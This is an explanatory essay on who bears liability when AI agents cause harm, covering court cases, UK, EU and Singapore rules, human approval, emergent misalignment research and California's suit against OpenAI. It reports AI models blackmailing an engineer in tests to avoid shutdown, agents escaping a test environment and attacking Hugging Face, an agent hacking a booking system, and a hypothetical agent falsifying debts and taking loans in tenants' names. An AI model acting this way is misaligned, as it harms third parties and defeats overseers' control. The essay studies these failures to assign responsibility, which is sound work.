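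In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

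Lin's reasoning comes close to the distinction between reactive and self-directed behaviour. The employer makes the decision when software sorts applications by a rule the employer wrote, but the supplier also takes part in it when the software produces its own ranking. The employers remain subject to discrimination law in both cases, so the supplier's liability adds to theirs and does not replace it.

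### What regulators expect of deployers

British regulators have addressed AI agents more directly than the courts have. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The CMA expects a business to test the agent before using it, have a person check its decisions, and act quickly when it goes wrong. If the agent handles refunds, for example, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers to check whether it applied the right time limits.

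The guidance is not itself law, but businesses that break the consumer law it explains can be fined. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a note by the law firm RPC. The guidance seems stricter than its comparison with employees implies. An employer is usually not liable for wrongdoing unrelated to an employee's job, whereas the CMA tells businesses without qualification that they will be responsible if an agent does something illegal.

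The CMA works with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026 the forum published *The future of agentic AI*, a paper meant to encourage debate. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, the paper describes a "many hands problem", in which liability is harder to attribute because a model's maker, a product's maker and a deployer all contribute to an outcome. The paper gives the deployer the job of overseeing the agent in operation, and says no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

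The four regulators kept to this position in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of October 30 on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. They hold that autonomy does not diminish a deployer's responsibility. That settles who must comply with the law, but not whether the deployer knew enough to deserve blame.

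On November 24 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial services. As Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether the firm built it or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls those risks require, including under stress. A bank that says only its supplier understood the agent would therefore be admitting that it had not met this requirement.

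Albu writes that the FCA also wants financial firms to work out how to recognise other people's agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether to accept payments they order. If a customer's agent sends money to the wrong account, the investigator may need to examine the bank's decision to accept the order as well as the agent's configuration. Makers of agents may also need a licence if their products move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it.

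Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, offers voluntary, practical guidance. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools, access and autonomy before deployment, and to define checkpoints at which a human must approve the agent's actions, particularly irreversible ones. It also warns that people may trust a system too readily, and recommends checking whether their oversight works in practice. Ignoring this advice is not in itself illegal, but an injured party could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful deployer does.

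The EU AI Act imposes duties on deployers, mostly for high-risk systems. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep logs. These duties start on the same delayed dates as the Act's logging rules, the first of which is in December 2027.

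A deployer can also become what the Act calls a provider and take on the developer's heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 25, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident, since a staffing agency that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs may become a provider just by writing new standing instructions.

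The company that supplied the chatbot then stops being the provider for that use. It must still give the staffing agency information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The legal duties move to the agency, as the rival view of traceability predicts, but the agency doesn't thereby learn how the model was trained. If the chatbot marks down older applicants because of something in its training data, the agency may be legally responsible for a flaw it had no realistic way of finding in advance.

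### Whether human approval works

Most of these rules rely on a person checking what the system does, but figures on how people use agents give some reason to doubt that they check carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. A month earlier, it had found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience.

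Neither figure directly measures carelessness. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a 93% approval rate could be right. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped approving every step and begun to watch the work and intervene when necessary. To find out whether people read what they approve, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many users approved.

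Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran a comparable experiment in medicine to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but still only 46% when it was wrong.

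People also tend to miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the pictures, and 30% of the time when it appeared in one picture in a hundred. Reading a payment request is a different task, but a manager who has just approved 300 harmless payments is probably not checking the next one very carefully.

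A person in that position may be blamed for a failure she had little chance of preventing. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that she protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice in handling because they usually relied on automation. Much of the public discussion still focused on the pilots' mistakes.

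A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 both supports Elish's argument and shows its limits. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

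Vasquez could have watched the road, so she was partly responsible. But a company that pays someone to watch a machine that seldom needs help can expect their attention to wander. Uber could therefore have partly foreseen her failure, which an investigator who looked only at the operator would have missed.

A senior job title may attract blame in much the same way. Kervin (2026), in *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*, reports a survey by the software company 8x8 in which 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when others had control. This may be fairer than it sounds, because it is reasonable to expect a senior executive to explain what happened even if someone else deserves the blame.

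Defenders of human approval reply that it works if requests are rare and informative. An office manager who needs two minutes to check a payment would need six hours and forty minutes to check 200, but only ten minutes to check the five largest. Technical limits can also make many requests unnecessary. Anthropic reported in 2025 that running its coding agent inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites it can reach, cut permission requests by 84%.

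In the PocketOS case, for example, Crane would have learned very little from a message asking him to approve a command containing a long volume number. If the message had warned that the command would permanently delete his customers' live records and every backup, he would probably have refused. Crane proposes a similar check, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. The request also has to reach someone with the right to decide. Ash asked before resetting its email setup, and Natalie approved twice, but the setup belonged to someone else.

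An approval in the log is only partial evidence against the person who gave it. The investigator also needs to know what she saw on the screen, how many requests she received that day, and whether she could refuse without getting into trouble for delaying the work. If the deployer gave her half an hour to review 200 requests, her approval is better evidence of the deployer's fault than of hers.

Even a well-designed approval step can catch only harms that are visible in a single decision. A recruiter who reviews an AI system's rejections one at a time may find each one defensible and never notice that the system rejects older applicants more often. To detect this pattern, the deployer has to compare results across thousands of applications.

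## Tracing an act to the developer who trained the model

A deployer that compares thousands of rejections may find a bias it did nothing to create. Training can also be the main cause of a single act. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else to make room. If replays trace behaviour like this to the model, the investigator should look at what its developer did.

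### What a developer controls

| What the developer decides | How firmly it controls the result | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It picks the sources, but nobody can read them all or foresee everything a model will learn from them | Filtering rules, and searches of the data for similar acts |
| Rewards | It decides what to reward, but the model may find an unwanted way to earn it | Scoring rules, and examples of high-scoring runs |
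| Default behaviour | It can make an act much rarer, but seldom impossible | Replays without any standing instructions |
| Product safeguards | Firmly in its own product, hardly at all once others run the model themselves | Which filters and limits were on |
| Testing | It chooses the tests and how long they run | All results, and a list of tests it skipped |
| Warnings | Fully | What staff knew, and whom they told |
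| Release | Fully, until outsiders download the model | Minutes of the release decision |

The developer's control increases from the top of the table to the bottom. Engineers can rarely find the part of a model that makes it lie and correct it as they would a faulty line of code, but their company can test for longer or delay the release. Saying that nobody could have predicted an act therefore explains something about training, but the developer still has to explain why it released a model whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

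In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but its test scores and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the model to flatter users, but people there chose the reward and decided to release the update despite the testers' doubts.

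### Published statements of intended conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the deployer's instructions, and the deployer's above the user's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Anthropic writes that it uses the document in training, that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, and that the company will be open about any departures, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

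An investigator can compare an act with the version of the document in force when the developer trained the model. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot not to discuss competitors, and the chatbot doesn't mention that a rival sells the same kettle for less. Both documents let deployers set such limits, so the omission follows from a design choice, and the dispute is about whether that choice was reasonable. If the chatbot instead invents a fault in the rival's kettle, it goes against what both companies say they want. The likely cause is then a training failure, unless someone found a way around the training, and the dispute is about how well the developer tested for lying and what it did about any lies it found.

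A rule against an act also shows that the developer had thought of it. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users, so the model's flattery was a training failure of a kind OpenAI had foreseen. A general admission that models may break the rules is not much of a defence, because customers can't learn from it which failures to guard against.

These documents settle fewer cases than they might seem to, partly because their many principles are broad. An act can satisfy one principle while breaking another, as when an agent helps its user by harming a stranger. Anthropic's constitution also covers its general-release models but not every specialised one, so it may be a poor guide to what the company intended for an experimental model. If courts treated every departure from these documents as proof of fault, companies would have a good reason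 to publish vaguer ones. Courts could reduce that risk by using the documents as evidence of what a developer intended and foresaw, rather than as a promise of perfect behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that training can produce conduct nobody chose comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

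The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and, when asked how to make a quick buck, suggested violence. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open-ended questions and had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. About 20% of its answers met this test, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

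Other kinds of training have similar effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All of it caused broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is less likely to catch, caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers had the same result. However, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

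Training data doesn't have to be harmful to produce misaligned answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports on models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A model trained on unpopular tastes gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%), and one trained on toilet humour gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%). A developer who screened this data for malicious content would have found nothing to remove.

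Tests can also miss the effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, which is closer to how bad examples would get into a real training set. They asked the usual questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer like Python code.

| Model | Normal questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
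|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that both models were safe.

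It is also unclear how easily a developer can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples removed the misalignment completely, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with code-related prompts after 10,000 such examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first saw a model recover after 40 good examples of financial advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

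All these rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that many studies use from fewer than ten to about fifty questions, and that results change with the choice of judge and thresholds. They tested eight models and 13 training sets on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways, so a high overall rate is poor evidence that training caused the particular act under investigation.

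The researchers also ran a comparison that an investigator could copy. For 12 of the 13 training sets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, and these second models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Everything else about the training was the same, so the content of the bad answers must have caused the change. Usually only the developer can run this test on a commercial model, because it requires the original training data.

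### How far developers can shape conduct

Developers can also deliberately change how a model behaves in situations well beyond its training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a lack of safety training for situations in which the model acts as an agent. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If they are right, people at Anthropic unintentionally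 contributed to the blackmail by choosing training examples that left out the situation in which it occurred.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, matched the best of these results with about 1/28 as much text. It also improved the model's behaviour on a broader audit, which training on near-copies of the test had not done. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

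This is Anthropic's account of its own products, and most of the experiments used two fairly small, older models. Kutasov and colleagues also say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't cover. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey was less optimistic in a December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

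The two accounts are compatible, because a method can work well on several tests and still be unreliable elsewhere. Together they let an investigator expect more of a developer. Now that Anthropic has published a method that reduces blackmail and similar acts using few resources, a company that never tried a similar method has more to explain. A company that did try one still has to test its model in situations unlike the training examples, since it can't assume good behaviour will carry over.

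### Foreseeing the kind of failure but not the instance

A developer can know that a kind of failure will happen without knowing when, where or to whom. Suppose a model does something destructive in one in 100,000 sessions. If customers run two million sessions a day, the developer can expect about 20 destructive acts daily, but it can't predict which customers they will affect.

It may also miss the problem in testing. The chance of seeing no destructive act in *n* test sessions is:

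(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a model acts destructively in one session in 100,000, the chance of seeing no such act in testing is about 90% over 10,000 sessions and still about 5% over 300,000. A developer who ran 10,000 sessions without trouble could be fairly confident only that the true rate was below about one in 3,300. With two million sessions a day, that could still mean about 600 destructive acts daily. Even a rare failure is almost certain to happen when a model is widely released, and the developer knows how widely it plans to release the model.

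Research on emergent misalignment has made some failures more predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close a model's internal representations of 822 prompts were to those of the harmful training examples before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answers tended to become after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could partly predict its later alignment scores.

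Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so their method predicts which kinds of question are risky, not what the model will say to a particular person. They also knew the training examples were harmful. A developer who knew that would normally remove them, so the method is most useful for data that somebody already suspects is harmful.

Courts have long had to decide how precisely a defendant must have foreseen an accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in an Edinburgh street. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos cement cover fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a chemical reaction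 made the liquid erupt over a worker. The Court of Appeal found for the employer. It accepted that someone might have foreseen a splash but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

The outcome can therefore depend on how broadly a court describes what happened. Few people would have predicted that an agent would hack a gym's booking system to remove a stranger from a class. But developers have known for some time that agents sometimes exceed their permissions to finish a task, and the act was foreseeable if it is described that way. The broader description seems fairer when the same precaution would have prevented every version of the accident. Even without predicting the gym case, a developer can test whether its agent stays out of systems it has no permission to enter.

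What a developer could have foreseen also depends on when they trained the model. Hardly anyone in 2024 would have expected that training a model on insecure code could make it praise Nazis, but a developer who fine-tunes a model today can read dozens of papers on the subject. Relying on one set of standard questions has also been harder to defend since April 2026, when Dubiński and colleagues showed how a misaligned model can pass them.

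### Negligence, defective design and failure to warn

A developer may be negligent in testing, for example by skipping a check that its competitors carry out, or in release, for example if managers overrule testers without a good reason. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

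Tracing an act to the developer who trained the model is difficult while nobody has settled what careful AI development involves. In *Position*, a paper on AI agents and liability, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose using technical research to fill the gap. They would start from a system's autonomy, complexity and adaptability, and work out which harms these make foreseeable and what a developer can reasonably do about them. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the most serious gaps in liability remain with the companies that train models. If so, the need for a standard of care is greatest for those companies.

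A plaintiff may not need to explain how the model works internally. Another law professor, Anat Lior, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. The argument is weaker for the fitness-class agent. A car that runs a red light has plainly failed, but the agent might have hacked the booking system because someone had configured it to try anything.

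A claim for defective design concerns the product rather than the developer's carelessness, although in many US states the difference is small. Courts there ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. The best evidence is an alternative that already existed. In a lawsuit over the Claude Mythos 5 break-ins, the plaintiff could point to the unreleased version that Anthropic had trained to accept impossible tasks. Anthropic could reply that the version it chose was more usable, which is a legitimate part of the comparison.

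A product that departs from its maker's intended design can be defective no matter how careful the maker was. Lawyers might argue that a document such as the Model Spec sets out the intended design, so a model that contradicts it is like a bottle that leaves the factory cracked. But a cracked bottle differs from the others made with it, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw, so courts may prefer to treat the flaw as a problem with the design.

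A failure-to-warn claim covers risks that the developer knew or should have known about and that users would not expect. A user who reads that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't learn from it that an agent may hack a website. Even a good warning protects only those who receive it, and the person who lost a place in the class had no dealings with the developer.

The best-known US case to test these claims is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She brought claims for negligence, defective design and failure to warn against the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack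 of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She let the case against Google proceed partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app, the underlying language model.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Conway's distinction makes it easier to sue over features that a developer firmly controls, such as age checks. It is less clear how the distinction applies to a harmful sentence that the model produced because of something in its training.

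Florida took a similar approach when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state treats ChatGPT as a product subject to liability, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. Florida could therefore lose on strict liability and still win by proving that OpenAI was careless.

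### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to make some of these claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, and so AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage.

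A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a company builds a defective model into its product, the model's developer can be liable as a component maker.

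Because the developer holds most of the evidence, the directive also lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It presumes that the product was defective if the developer doesn't comply with the order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

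Another presumption, which seems written with AI in mind, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. Complete logs and test results make this much easier, so companies have a reason to keep them.

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or private data, so it would not help most of the people in the earlier examples. PocketOS could not use it to recover its business losses, nor could the customer who paid for a room in Lisbon use it to recover the money. Someone whose agent deleted a family's photographs might be able to claim compensation.

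A developer also has a defence if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control. The test is what was scientifically known, whether or not the company's staff had read it, so each published study of emergent misalignment makes the defence harder to use. Member states may exclude this defence.

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. Delay matters to claimants because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to rely on the old product liability law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as the old wording allowed. The old rules also continue to cover products already on the market.

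### California v. OpenAI

California is trying to hold a developer responsible for what an unreleased model did. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack its agents carried out on Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI had trained the models, configured the test and set the task, so no deployer or outside user could share the blame.

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not product liability. Under the competition law, it doesn't have to show that any particular person lost money. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

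In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". The claims are compatible if the first is about the kind of failure and the second about the particular instance. A company that knows its models are unpredictable and good at hacking has a strong reason to contain them, even if it can't predict whom they will attack.

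The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment. If proven, this would be the state's best evidence that the attack was foreseeable. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and according to Xinhua the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total is less useful without dates, because only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI about the attack. Later incidents are relevant to whether OpenAI fixed the problem. The difference between the two figures supports a separate claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.

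The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from the models it was testing. OpenAI can reasonably answer that nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. But removing those safeguards makes it more important to isolate the test and monitor the agents, and a developer has firm control over both. The state could therefore succeed without explaining what in the training made the agents attack.

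OpenAI has responded publicly that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company also points to stronger safeguards and the reports it has published since the attack. OpenAI also says it notified the organisations affected, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

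If even careful companies have this problem, that is some evidence that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but it is also evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem. American courts have been reluctant to excuse a bad habit because a whole industry shares it, at least in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

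## Why the trace weakens when a system holds goals and plans

California can win its case against OpenAI without naming an employee who wanted the attack on Hugging Face. Blaming a particular person is harder, because that person must have understood the system well enough and had enough control over it. Philosophers began asking how much understanding and control is enough when governments started to debate autonomous weapons. Nearly everyone in that debate wanted people to keep "meaningful" control, but few could define what made control meaningful.

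### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential definition of such control with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose an office manager tells a bookkeeping agent to pay an invoice, and the supplier then emails to say the invoice was a duplicate. The manager has an obvious reason not to pay twice, even though she never mentioned duplicates. The agent tracks her reasons if it finds the email and stops, whereas if it pays, it follows her instruction without tracking them.

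The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Someone who could have understood but didn't try still counts, so a deployer can't avoid responsibility by not reading the manual.

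A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier, but the person who laid it knows what it does. An agent that nobody at a firm understands may meet the tracking condition for years because it happens to serve the firm's purposes. When it eventually does something terrible, nobody at the firm will have been in a position to foresee it.

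Neither condition requires a person to approve every act, so the standard is useful for agents that are supposed to work unsupervised. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a system meets the standard, since the person approving may not understand the request.

Both conditions draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of human responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On that theory, people are responsible for conduct produced by a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to chains of people and machines. If nobody could have stopped the machine when it did the damage, someone may still be responsible for an earlier decision.

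The definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant. A restaurant owner who wants fake reviews has a reason for them, and the review site has a reason to forbid them. An investigator can therefore ask separately whether the system responded to the user's reasons, the deployer's and the developer's. A marketing agent that posts the reviews has tracked only the owner's reasons.

### Five steps that weaken the trace

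Suppose a letting agency, which manages rented flats for their owners, gives an AI agent the job of chasing late payments. The agency's manager can lose track of what the agent does in five ways.

| Step | What happens at the letting agency | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| A broad goal leaves the means open | The manager asks the agent to "bring down unpaid rent" | The manager's knowledge |
| Planning finds means nobody considered | The agent applies for loans in tenants' names, and the loans pay the rent | Everyone's knowledge |
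| A goal arises in training | The model has learned to make reported totals improve, so it marks some debts as paid | Control |
| Persistence carries the goal into new settings | The lender blocks the agent, which turns to the payroll systems of tenants' employers | Control |
| Agents influence one another | Another lender's agent offers larger loans, and the letting agency's agent accepts them | Causation |

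When the manager gives the agent a broad goal, she knows what she wants but not how the agent will get it. Her request is still a cause of what follows, and she keeps a good deal of control, since she can forbid methods or ask to see a plan. But most of her reasons never reach the agent. She doesn't want it to defraud or harass anyone, for example, but it wouldn't occur to her to write this down for a human rent collector. The tracking condition fails unless the agent supplies the reasons she left out.

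Planning weakens the trace because a system that plans can find methods that nobody thought to forbid. For example, applying for a loan in someone's name involves looking up their details, filling in a form and submitting it. An agency may have allowed its system to take each of these steps for good reasons, such as checking references, so approving steps one at a time could let the whole application through.

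Planning can also make the replay test misleading. Suppose an investigator removes the agent's access to the lender's website, and in the replays the agent asks employers for wage advances instead. Tenants still end up with debts they never agreed to just as often, so the access seems to have made no difference, even though the agent used it in the original run. Similarly, a person who wants to get home takes another road when the usual one is closed. The psychologist Fritz Heider described this feature of purposeful behaviour in 1958 and called it equifinality.

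Equifinality, where several routes lead to the same outcome, weakens the causal link between the harm and any one tool or permission, but strengthens the link between the harm and the goal. If the investigator replaces "bring down unpaid rent" with "list the tenants who owe rent", all the routes to the harm may disappear. Planning therefore makes it easier to trace the harm causally to whoever set the goal, although that person did not know how the system would pursue it.

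When a goal arises in training, no one intended it. The manager didn't ask the agent to falsify its totals, the agency didn't configure it to, and the developer meant to reward honest work. The system is responding to a reason that no human has, so the tracking condition fails completely. Control weakens most, because the manager's instructions now compete with a goal she can't see, and the developer can change that goal only by further training, with uncertain results. Causation remains, since the goal came from the developer's choice of rewards, and good tests could restore some of the knowledge. How often this happens is unclear, because the evidence that current models hold stable goals is mixed.

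Persistence weakens control because a deployer's limits cover only the systems it configured. The letting agency can cap payments in its own software, but it can't change the settings in an employer's payroll system, and the employer doesn't know that the agent exists. Control can also weaken over time. The manager who set the goal in March may have left by June, and her limits may influence the agent less the longer it works, just as Anthropic's reminders had less influence on Mythos 5 the longer it worked. The tracing condition can also fail if the people who understood the agent as a rent collector didn't know what it could do to a payroll system.

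An agent's acts can depend partly on what other agents do. If several lenders' agents would have made the same offer, replaying events without one of them would change the outcome little. The tracing condition can fail even if every firm is careful, because the staff at each firm may understand their own agent while nobody understands what the agents do together.

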